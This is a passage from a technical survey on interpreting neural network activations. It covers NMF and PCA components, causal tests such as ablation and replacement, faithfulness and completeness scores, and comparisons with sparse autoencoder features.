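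Too high a rank splits a single part into several components. Two components may weight nearly the same units but be active at different times, or a component may be active in only one run. The matched scores also usually drop. At rank 3, NMF could describe the three-token run with the components (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The coefficients at moment 2 could then be (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or any mixture of the two. With (0, 0, 1), the run appears to have three successive phases, although the middle phase's component is the sum of the other two.

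A split can also be a legitimate refinement. Matena and Raffel took components from small dictionaries whose top 16 examples all had the same predicted answer, and matched them to the most similar components in larger dictionaries. On the film reviews, 86 per cent of these finer components kept the same predicted answer, as expected if a general component divides into special cases. On the task with 151 possible answers, only 47 per cent did. Matena and Raffel suspect that some of the coarse components for that task covered several answers and were therefore merged parts.

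They also counted components whose top examples shared a correct answer but not a predicted one. They take this as a sign of an influence that other influences can outweigh. On the 151-answer task, the share of these components fell from 13.7 per cent in a 512-component dictionary to 8.0 per cent in a 2,048-component one, but their number rose from about 70 to about 164. Maximising the share of clear components would therefore discard many of these components. When several ranks remain plausible after the tests, the components that appear at all of those ranks are the safest to interpret.

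### From a component to a name

A component's name is a hypothesis about when that component is active. The researcher starts with the units that have large weights, which are especially helpful if earlier work has established what some of them do. Units with large activations tend to have large raw weights, so it helps to compare each weight with the unit's usual activation. The researcher then lists the moments when the component's coefficient is highest, allowing only a few from each run so that one unusual run does not fill the list.

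The next step is to turn the component's name into a rule that someone can apply without seeing the coefficients, such as "this token is a name that appeared earlier". That person applies the rule to moments from unseen runs, sampled across the whole range of coefficients, including those near zero. Suppose that 40 of 200 moments fit the rule, and that the coefficient is high at 25 moments, 20 of which fit the rule. The rule then fits 80 per cent of the moments with high coefficients, but the coefficient is high at only half the moments that fit the rule. Someone who looked only at the top moments could estimate the first figure but not the second.

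Matena and Raffel showed people groups of five examples. Half of the groups contained a component's top examples, and the other half contained random examples. For examples from a task of assigning questions to topics, the evaluators saw a common theme in 78 per cent of the components and 3 per cent of the random groups. For trivia questions, the figures were 90 and 1 per cent. The random groups are a valuable control because people can find themes in almost anything. However, a theme shared by five top examples may still be too broad or too narrow to use as the component's name.

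In one of Matena and Raffel's case studies, a component seemed to respond to praise for a named person's work on a film. Its average coefficient across its top 128 examples was 0.192. Rewriting the reviews to be negative cut this to 0.014, and removing the names cut it to 0.094, so both parts of the description had some support. But several new reviews praising Tarantino, Streep and other named film-makers had a coefficient of zero. The description was therefore too broad, and Matena and Raffel could not say exactly what was missing.

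The other component responded to questions such as "What is your favorite Coldplay song?" but not to "What is your favorite song?". Two more components responded to questions without a qualifier like "Coldplay". A component's name can therefore depend on the other components in the dictionary, and a different rank might have combined all these questions into one component.

Shafran and colleagues automate the process for semi-NMF. GPT-4o-mini describes each component from its top contexts, and they test the description on five new sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. They take the highest cosine similarity between the component and any token in each sentence, average it over each set, and calculate

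log(average for concept sentences / average for neutral sentences).

More than three quarters of the components scored above zero across the layers and models tested. This threshold is lenient, because a positive score only means that the concept sentences had a higher average. Sentences written to express a concept also do so more clearly than much ordinary text. These results do not show how the scores compare with those of SAE features.

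### Groups of neurons in an image classifier

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) applied NMF to the activations of one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, for a single image. The matrix had a row for each position in the image and a column for each channel. Each component was therefore a group of channels, and its coefficients formed a map of where in the image that group was active.

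Olah and colleagues wanted few enough groups for a person to take in. The accompanying notebook for Lucid, their software library, uses six groups for a picture of a dog and a cat and five for a picture of flowers. It shows each group as a synthetic image that strongly activates that group. Olah and colleagues argue that describing the groups in words would lose detail, since the network has several detectors for floppy ears that differ in droopiness and length.

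The notebook also uses gradients to estimate each group's effect on the classifier's scores. Two of the six groups in the dog-and-cat picture raised the score for "Labrador retriever" by about 3.7 each, while the others had effects between −2.1 and 0.7. These estimates help interpret a group but do not test its meaning on other images. Olah and colleagues say that each image needs its own set of groups, so there is no shared dictionary of named groups to check on unseen images.

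### Objects in a video game

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) fitted a single dictionary to many images. They studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which an agent must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. They recorded a layer with 32 channels on a few thousand frames from its play, sampled at long intervals, which keeps near copies out of the data. Each row of X was one position in one frame.

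At rank 16, they labelled the components by hand from the image patches with the highest coefficients. Some labels were specific, such as "coin", and others were uncertain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Most components put nearly all their weight on one channel, so naming a component often meant naming a channel. The coin component also responded to a white square in the corner of the screen that indicates speed, so its name was correct only for some positions in the frame.

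*Understanding RL Vision* obtained more relevant components by factorising attributions instead of activations. Attributions estimate how much each activation contributes to the network's prediction of success. They can be negative, which NMF doesn't allow, so the paper put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. At rank 4, the components represented buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

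To check two of the names, they edited the weights so that the next layer ignored a component. Without the buzzsaw component, the agent failed because of buzzsaws in 12.76 per cent of levels, up from 0.37 per cent, and its other failures hardly changed. This is better evidence for the name than any list of image patches could be. But making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate to 32.20 per cent, so the result doesn't show that the component contains all the network's information about them.

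Hilton and colleagues also had two researchers judge eight components in each of several networks. For one network trained on only 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5 per cent of the components interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. For networks trained on 100,000 levels, the ratings ranged from 70 to 96 per cent. One person's ratings are a poor basis for claims about how many components are interpretable, especially when the components are hard to read.

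### Squares on a chessboard

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* uses the same arrangement, with board squares in place of image positions. Each square of each position has its own row, so 10,000 chess positions give 640,000 rows. The paper fits 36 components to each block of the network, 720 in total, and displays the coefficients as maps on the board.

A chess player can easily recognise some of these maps. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* describes components that show good candidate moves and threats from the opponent's pieces. But most components in the later layers remain unexplained. Recognising a pattern on a board is also weaker evidence than a test with a stated rule. "Threats from the opponent's pieces" would be easy to test, because a chess program can list every threatened square in new positions. One could then count the threatened squares with low coefficients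 and the safe squares with high ones.

### Factorising sensitivity instead of activity

NPEFF, which Matena and Raffel revised in 2026, starts from a different kind of data. For an input x, let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the model's weights, where y is a possible answer. The Fisher information matrix for that example is

F(x) = average of ggᵀ over the answers y, weighted by their probabilities.

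If δ is a small change to the weights, the model's predictions for x change by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. F(x) therefore describes which weight changes would affect this prediction. NPEFF approximates the matrix for example i as

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ dⱼᵀdⱼ,

where the coefficients Hᵢⱼ cannot be negative and each dⱼ is a row vector with one entry per weight. Flattening every matrix into a row turns this into X ≈ HD, a form of semi-NMF in which each component must have the shape dⱼᵀdⱼ.

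Activity that has no effect on the prediction does not contribute to F(x), however much it varies, but it could dominate a PCA of the activations. A unit that never varies can still contribute to F(x), because the prediction may be sensitive to the weights that use it. On the film reviews, the model predicted the same answer for all of the top 16 examples in 69 per cent of NPEFF components, compared with 11 per cent for a singular value decomposition of activations. This measure favours a method built from the model's predictions, so it is weak evidence about which dictionary better describes the circuit's activity.

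A row now represents a prediction instead of a state, so the coefficients trace a trajectory only if each token has its own matrix. A component is also a direction in weight space, so one cannot name it from a list of active units. Matena and Raffel use top examples and edited inputs to interpret components, and they confirm a component's role by changing the weights along its direction.

For a model with 360 million weights, each matrix has about 10¹⁷ entries, so Matena and Raffel store compressed gradients and never build the full matrix. They also scale all the matrices to the same size, because otherwise a few unusual examples would dominate the fit. Even with compression, preparing one film review took about 0.49 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.0036 seconds to record its activations.

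## Testing whether a component affects the model

A component can rebuild the recorded states well and have an accurate name without affecting the model's output. To measure its effect, a researcher changes the component while the model runs and compares the output with that of a normal run.

### Ablation, replacement and steering

Let x be the circuit's state at one moment, d a component and h its coefficient in that state. The three usual tests put a new state in place of x and let the rest of the model run as normal:

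| Test | New state | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − hd | Does the model need this component for the behaviour? |
| Replacement | x + (h′ − h)d, with h′ from another run | Does the component carry the information that differs between the two inputs? |
| Steering | x + αd, for a strength α | Can a push in this direction change the output as the component's name predicts? |

A drop in accuracy after ablation means the model relied on something the ablation removed. If accuracy stays the same, the component may still matter, because another part of the model may carry the same information. Replacing the component's coefficient with its value from another input gives more specific evidence when the two inputs differ in only one respect, such as the order of two names. It also keeps the coefficient within the range that real inputs produce.

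Steering can change a component's activation by any amount. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to hunger in a story. Setting it to −5 times its activation made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and "spin", "point" and "wonder" more likely. This is good evidence that the neuron can control these words, but because the change was so large, it is weaker evidence of how much the neuron contributes in an ordinary run.

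All three formulas keep the part of the state that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the researcher replaced the state with an edited reconstruction instead, the output could change merely because that part was missing. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAEs left only 1 to 15 per cent of the variance unexplained, but removing their errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

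It is therefore worth testing the whole dictionary before any single component. Each activation x is the sum of a reconstruction x̂ and an error e. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) first run the model on x̂ alone to test whether the reconstruction is enough for the task. They then keep e but replace x̂ with its average, and compare the damage with the damage from replacing all of x with its average. If replacing only x̂ does much less damage, the error still contains information that the model uses for the task.

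### Removing a component that overlaps with others

PCA components are orthogonal, so subtracting a component's contribution is the same as projecting out its direction. In centred PCA, both operations set the component to its average value. NMF components can share units, so the two operations differ.

The three-token run has the components (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). To remove the first from a state, one can subtract its contribution, or project out its direction by subtracting ((x · d)/(d · d))d:

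| State | Coefficient of (1, 1, 0) | After subtraction | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 2, 1) | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (−½, ½, 1) |
| (0, 2, 2) | 0 | (0, 2, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) |

In the last state, the component is absent, so subtraction correctly changes nothing. Projection removes half of unit two's activity, all of which belongs to the other component, and makes unit one negative. A ReLU circuit cannot produce the resulting state, (−1, 1, 2). If the output changed, we could not tell whether it changed because the model depends on the component or because the state is impossible.

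Subtraction can also produce impossible states when the fit is imperfect. In the earlier example of units that fire one at a time, the merged component (1, 1, 0) has a coefficient of ½ in the state (1, 0, 0). Subtracting half the component leaves (½, −½, 0). One can set the negative value to zero, but the edit then differs from removing the component, so it makes sense to report how often this correction is needed and how large it is.

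Mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average over a dataset, needs similar care. The coefficient of (1, 1, 0) averages 1 over the run. Using that average at the last moment changes (0, 2, 2) to (1, 3, 2), which adds a component that was absent and raises unit two above its constant value of 2. Setting the coefficient to zero is therefore usually a better way to test what happens when an NMF component is missing.

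The result also depends on the other components in the dictionary. If a rank-3 fit includes (1, 2, 1) as a third component, it can describe the middle state with that component alone. Subtracting the contribution of (1, 1, 0) then changes nothing, although the activity is the same as before. Researchers should therefore remove similar components together as well as separately.

### Faithfulness and completeness

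Ablation can also test a group of components, neurons or other parts. The faithfulness score from circuit discovery applies here too. For the whole model M and the kept parts C, it is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the average score on the task and ∅ is the model with every part ablated. Marks and colleagues ablate a part by setting it to its average value, not to its value on a corrupted input. In their subject–verb agreement benchmark, the score measures the model's preference for the right form of a verb over the wrong one.

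They measure completeness by removing C and keeping everything else:

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The ideal faithfulness is 1 and the ideal completeness is 0, so a lower completeness score is better, despite the name. Suppose the whole model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1, the kept parts alone 4.2, and the model without them 1.8. The faithfulness is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.8, and the completeness is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.2. The kept parts recover 80% of the behaviour on their own, and 20% of it remains when they are removed.

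The scores need not add up to 1. Suppose two components contribute to an answer and the researcher keeps only the first:

| How the model uses the two components | Faithfulness of the first | Completeness of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| It needs both | 0 | 0 |
| It adds equal contributions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The faithfulness score alone would not reveal the backup in the first case, and the completeness score alone would make half of the mechanism in the second case look like all of it.

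Under an older definition of completeness, researchers ablate randomly chosen parts of the circuit and check whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike (*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, 2024). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports a concern that too few random choices make this check unreliable, and instead measures the model's performance after removing the whole circuit. Completeness scores are comparable only if they use the same definition.

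Researchers should choose components on one set of examples and test them on another. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* selects neurons on 300 pairs of agreement sentences and tests them on 40 others. About 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to reach nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the parts left out of the circuit would have suppressed the behaviour. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that readers misinterpret at first. One circuit scored 3.48 and another 0.20. Their average, 1.84, would not represent either circuit.

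The lowest realistic score can also be above zero. On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC Challenge, *Query Circuits* (2025) found scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 both for randomly built circuits and for models without the discovered circuit. A score of 0.15 after removing a circuit would therefore be no better than chance on these tests.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

Replacement along a direction can change the output even if the model does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They explain it with a network that turns an input x into three hidden units,

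(x, 0, x),

and computes its output as twice unit two plus unit three. The output is therefore x. Unit one varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Unit two is dormant: it is always zero, but would affect the output if it changed.

For example, the inputs 1 and 5 produce the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the second state's value is 4/√2 larger than the first's. Replacing the first state's value along this direction with the second's adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. But the signal in a normal run passes through unit three, which the replacement has not changed. The output changed because the difference in unit one activated unit two.

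The same can happen in the MLP blocks of a transformer. Each block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but the residual stream has only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. A direction can combine a disconnected dimension that varies with the input and a dormant dimension that can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that replacing the state along it changes the model's answer as intended. The information to replace was whether the repeated name came first or second. A successful replacement makes the model favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. They measured the percentage by which the model's preference for the right name fell:

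| What they replaced | In the layer 8 MLP | In the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, the trained direction had a large effect, but replacing the whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect also disappeared without the disconnected part. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful representation. (Between them, the later attention heads read every direction of the residual stream, so no part of it is exactly disconnected. Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three important later heads do not read.)

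They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is strong evidence that replacing the activation along a direction can succeed even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, and checking how a direction fits into the rest of the computation as well as its effect on the output.

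### The reply, and a comparison with the whole state

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they apply it to unit three, which Makelov and colleagues consider the faithful direction. Removing the disconnected part of this direction changes it from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using the new vector to replace the value for input 1 with that for input 5 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

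This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a direction of length one, and with that rescaling the output is 5, so the whole effect remains. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but this calculation contradicts that. The test still fails in this network for a different reason, which is that only one direction affects the output. Removing the disconnected part turns any connected direction into that one, so the supposedly illusory direction also keeps its whole effect. The test is more informative in a real MLP block, where hundreds of directions can affect the output.

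Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are harder to dismiss. In the MLP, the trained direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The percentage in the table can also mislead, because if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts often contribute to one answer, so three shifts of this size could together change it. A second experiment, on recalling facts, trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for that pair.

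Makelov and colleagues also concede that their results could mean the MLP contains two relevant directions whose effects normally cancel. They consider this less likely, partly because of the random-weight result. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The experiments show that changing the output by intervening along a direction is not enough to establish that the model uses that direction in a normal run.

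*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns the comparison with the whole state into a general check. For small changes, the effect on the output is approximately w · Δ, where Δ is the change in the state and w is the gradient of the output. If Δ is split into parts, their effects therefore add up to the effect of the whole. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts, taken together, change the output in the opposite direction.

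They trace most such excesses to the DAS training objective, which usually rewards larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, DAS found a direction in the last state before the output. Replacing only the state's component along that direction moved the answer to a film-review task three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Training the direction to match the whole state's effect, with everything else unchanged, removed most of the excess.

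PCA does not have this incentive, because it uses only the states. Any component that explains some variance also gives no weight to directions in which the recorded states never vary. In the three-unit network, PCA would return (1, 0, 1)/√2, which gives no weight to the dormant unit but gives the disconnected unit as much weight as the one that carries the signal. The incentive can return if a researcher tries hundreds of components and reports those with the largest effects. Measuring the chosen components again on new runs reduces this problem.

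NMF components can still have effects that cancel. In the three-token run, we can replace the coefficients of the last state, (0, 2, 2), with those of the first, (2, 2, 0), one at a time. Changing only the coefficient of (1, 1, 0) from 0 to 2 gives (2, 4, 2), and changing only that of (0, 1, 1) from 2 to 0 gives (0, 0, 0). For a later neuron that reads only unit two, the first change raises the input by 2 and the second lowers it by 2, although this input is constant throughout the original run. Replacing both coefficients together leaves the input unchanged, which shows that the two effects cancel.

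### Controls for size, axes and single units

A large enough change to a state will disrupt almost any behaviour, so when Makelov and colleagues tested dictionaries in 2024, they measured the size of each edit as well as the number of dictionary entries it changed. Three controls help to separate the effect of changing a particular component from the effect of changing the state at all.

A component's effect can be compared with the effects of random directions of equal size. At each moment where the component changes the state by hd, the control adds a random vector of length ‖hd‖ instead. Repeating this with, say, 100 random directions shows how unusual the component's effect is. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports that its random interventions left behaviour unchanged, while those on interpretable features reversed it. In a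 ReLU circuit, random vectors can push many silent units below zero, so a useful second control shuffles the component's own weights among the active units before subtracting them. The results still need to be checked for negative values.

A random direction is a weak control if the circuit uses only a small part of the activation space. A stronger control is a direction within the space that the dictionary spans. For two PCA components d₁ and d₂, one can test the rotated pair (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2, which reconstructs the states equally well. If the rotated pair predicts the output as well as the original pair, the evidence supports the plane that both pairs span, but not the separate labels given to d₁ and d₂.

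Rotated NMF components may have negative weights, so another non-negative dictionary with the same error is a better control. The run (3, 4, 1), (2, 4, 2), (1, 4, 3) has two such dictionaries, the wide wedge and the narrow wedge. At the first moment, removing the wide wedge's component (1, 1, 0) leaves (0, 1, 1), but removing the narrow wedge's component (3, 4, 1) leaves (0, 0, 0). An ablation result can therefore depend on which of two equally good fits the program returned.

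**Single units.** The researcher ablates the unit with the largest weight in the component, then one chosen at random. If the top unit alone accounts for the effect, studying the component adds little to studying that unit. This was plausible in the CoinRun study, where most components put nearly all their weight on one channel.

### Damage to unrelated tasks

An ablation can pass all these controls because it damages something the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in their circuit study, which covers six tasks, including indirect object identification, addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each task and model, they set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 examples they had not used to find the circuit.

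Their first control was a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads, MLP blocks or neurons. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the random set, which would usually count as success. Their second control was to remove the circuits of the other five tasks:

| Parts and attribution method | Extra drop in accuracy from removing the task's own circuit |
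|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.7 percentage points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, relevance patching | 5.4 percentage points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 29.4 percentage points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 26.8 percentage points |

Relevance patching replaces EAP-IG's averaged gradients with a signal that conserves total attribution from layer to layer. The main contrast holds for both methods, and Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

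The circuits of heads and blocks were stable from example to example but hardly specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of which were MLP blocks. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and blocks that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's, only addition showed strong specific damage, losing 95 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 25 per cent on the other tasks. Neuron circuits vary far more between examples but were much more specific, although removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not affect accuracy on that task at all.

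One way to test a component of a circuit's activity is to remove it while the model performs several unrelated tasks. If removing a "repeated name" component lowers accuracy by 30 points on name sentences and 28 points on addition, the component matters to the model, but its label explains little of the damage. The removal must also change the activations by a similar amount in both tasks, because removing a component that is inactive during addition does no damage there, whatever the component represents. Subtracting the component's average contribution on the name task from the activations during addition would help to show whether a lack of damage is due only to inactivity, though it can put the model in unusual states.

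### Good explanations for random networks

Names and automated scores need a control too, because they can look good for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and a third used the weights from before training began.

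Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream had coordinates, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. For each of 100 random features per SAE, a version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation from examples, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. The score was the probability of ranking a correct highlight above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

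In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A further control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scored close to chance. The explanations therefore described a real pattern, but one that did not require training. A random network still gives the same token a similar vector each time, so a feature can respond reliably to one word and receive an accurate explanation.

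The random versions did score lower than the trained ones in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues also found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, but only in the trained networks.

The experiment used SAEs, but the same control is easy to run for PCA and NMF by fitting the same kind of dictionary to a randomised copy of the network and naming its components by the same procedure. If the names score equally well, the scores are not evidence of learned computation. Faithfulness cannot replace these scores for the random copy, because that network performs no better on the task with its parts intact than with them ablated. The denominator of faithfulness, m(M) − m(∅), is therefore close to zero, and the ratio is not meaningful.

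## Comparing the components with sparse autoencoder features

PCA, NMF and SAEs all describe a state as a weighted sum of dictionary vectors, so the causal tests above apply to each of them. The closest published comparisons use whole layers of language models, so applying their results to a single circuit requires some extrapolation. The SAE does much better in one comparison, worse in another and about as well as PCA in a third. Much of this disagreement arises because the comparisons hold different things fixed.

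### What to hold fixed

To compare the methods fairly, researchers record activations at the same site, score every method on the same unseen states, and edit the activations by the same amount in causal tests. Matching dictionary size is harder because it has two measures, the total number of vectors, m, and the number used for any one state, k. For PCA at rank 64, both are 64. An SAE might have 3,072 features and use 64 at a time. A researcher can match either m or k, but matching both would force the SAE to use all its features for every state, removing the sparsity that distinguishes it from PCA.

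A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose two units produce the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and each description may use only one coefficient per state:

| Dictionary | Share of squared activation lost |
|---|---|
| One uncentred PCA component for all states | 50% |
| Two components, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with each state using the better one | 25% |
| Four vectors, one for each state | 0% |

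PCA would also lose nothing with two coefficients per state. The four-vector dictionary therefore looks far better if we match k, but is no more accurate if both methods may use two vectors. A comparison should report m and k, preferably with the error at several values of each.

### A short list or a large dictionary

Components fitted to one circuit need little data. The semi-NMF experiments described below used 200 sentences, whereas even a modest SAE for GPT-2 used 5 million recorded states. If there are only ten components, a researcher can also inspect and ablate each one, and refit them all from many starting points. With thousands of features, the researcher must first choose which ones to study, and may choose badly.

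The short list of components also has disadvantages. If we fit a dictionary to prompts about repeated names, we cannot tell whether a "repeated name" component also responds to repeated numbers or repeated lines of code, because the data contains no such text. A broad corpus would include these cases. The components of two circuits also have no common numbering, so we cannot easily check whether both circuits use the same signal. If both circuits read from one layer, an SAE trained on that layer gives them a shared set of features. Finally, a low-rank dictionary will probably leave out a concept that appears in only a few of the prompts, because the concept adds little to the squared error.

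### Reconstruction at 64 coefficients

Delisle and Tan compared PCA with SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of nine language models. They matched the number of active coefficients at 64. Fixed PCA used the same 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA chose the 64 largest coefficients for each token separately. The SAEs had four times as many features as the residual stream had coordinates. The unexplained fractions for five of the models were:

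| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models. Adaptive PCA closed part of the gap, so some of the SAE's advantage comes from choosing different vectors for different tokens.

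These figures leave out the first principal component, which would have hidden the difference between the methods. In GPT-2, a few tokens with very large activations put about 97 per cent of the variance along that direction. Fixed PCA's error of 0.54 on the remaining 3 per cent is about 0.016 of the total variance, so with the first component included, fixed PCA would appear to explain 98.4 per cent of the variance and the SAE 99.6 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

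Excluding the component slightly favours PCA, which gets 64 coefficients in addition to that component, while the SAE has to use some of its 64 active features to reconstruct the component's direction. On the tokens with enormous activations in GPT-2, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active features were partly aligned with that direction.

Scoring on training data hardly affects this comparison. Delisle and Tan scored all the methods on states from the SAE's training set, which could make the SAE look better than it is, but the GPT-2 SAEs still had an error of 0.14 on separate test text.

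Dictionary size matters more. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, Delisle and Tan changed the number of features and the number active at a time:

| Features | Active at a time | Unexplained fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 64 | 0.176 |
| 3,072 | 32 | 0.183 |
| 3,072 | 64 | 0.149 |
| 3,072 | 128 | 0.113 |
| 6,144 | 64 | 0.131 |

Halving the dictionary did nearly as much harm as halving the number of active features. This makes sense because the choice of features carries information about the state. Specifying which 64 of 3,072 features are active takes about 444 bits, or 7 bits per coefficient. Adaptive PCA needs about 5 bits per coefficient to choose from GPT-2's 767 remaining components, and fixed PCA needs none. Descriptions with 64 coefficients therefore differ in length between the three methods.

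The result also covers every kind of sentence in a sample of Wikipedia, whereas a circuit's states on one task probably vary in fewer directions. If those states lay in a ten-dimensional space, PCA at rank 10 would reconstruct them exactly, and an SAE could not improve on that. Delisle and Tan's figures become more relevant as the prompts become more varied and the circuit gets larger.

### Important features that do not recur

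Another problem with the same enormous activations is that SAEs trained from different random starts reconstruct the dominant direction from different sets of features. PCA returns the same first component every time because the variance along that direction is far greater than along any other.

Suppose the dominant direction is (1, 0, 0) and a state has the value 8 along it. One SAE might use the features (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), and another might use (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). With a coefficient of 5 on each feature, both pairs add up to (8, 0, 0), but the cosine similarity between any feature of the first pair and any of the second is only 0.64. Delisle and Tan count a feature as recurring if the similarity is at least 0.7, so none of these would count.

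Removing one feature of the first pair leaves (4, −3, 0). This halves the activity along the dominant direction and introduces activity in unit two, where there was none. Delisle and Tan found that the second effect causes most of the rise in the model's loss. In four models, removing only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average rise.

Features of this kind therefore rank at the top when importance is measured by ablation. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. A researcher who used ablation to pick SAE features for comparison with PCA components would be picking some of the least reproducible features in the dictionary.

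The training objective matters because these SAEs limit only the number of active features. In the example, an L1 penalty would be lower for a single feature along (1, 0, 0), which needs a coefficient of 8, than for the pair, which needs coefficients that add up to 10. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6 to 95 per cent, with almost no change in sparsity or error.

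The preferred repair subtracts each state's first principal component, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred across random starts. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 per cent in the other models. Across the whole dictionary, recurrence stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so other features still depend on the random start.

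The repair also changed the results of a causal experiment. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 in each ranking and replaced their coefficients to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". With the original ranking, the edit never succeeded in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After the repair, it succeeded in 7 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 38 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. Leaving the partly aligned features out of the original ranking, without retraining, gave 9 and 32 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, all three rankings gave about 64 per cent.

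### Which descriptions are easier to read

In an early comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had a language model write and score explanations, and SAE features scored higher than directions from PCA and from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. The SAE features are probably easier to label, but the scoring method also favours them. An SAE coefficient is zero for most tokens and never negative, so one phrase can describe the tokens where it is high. A PCA coefficient can have one meaning when it is high and another when it is low, and an explanation of the high values will predict the low values badly. Heap and colleagues' results on random networks are another reason to be cautious about such scores.

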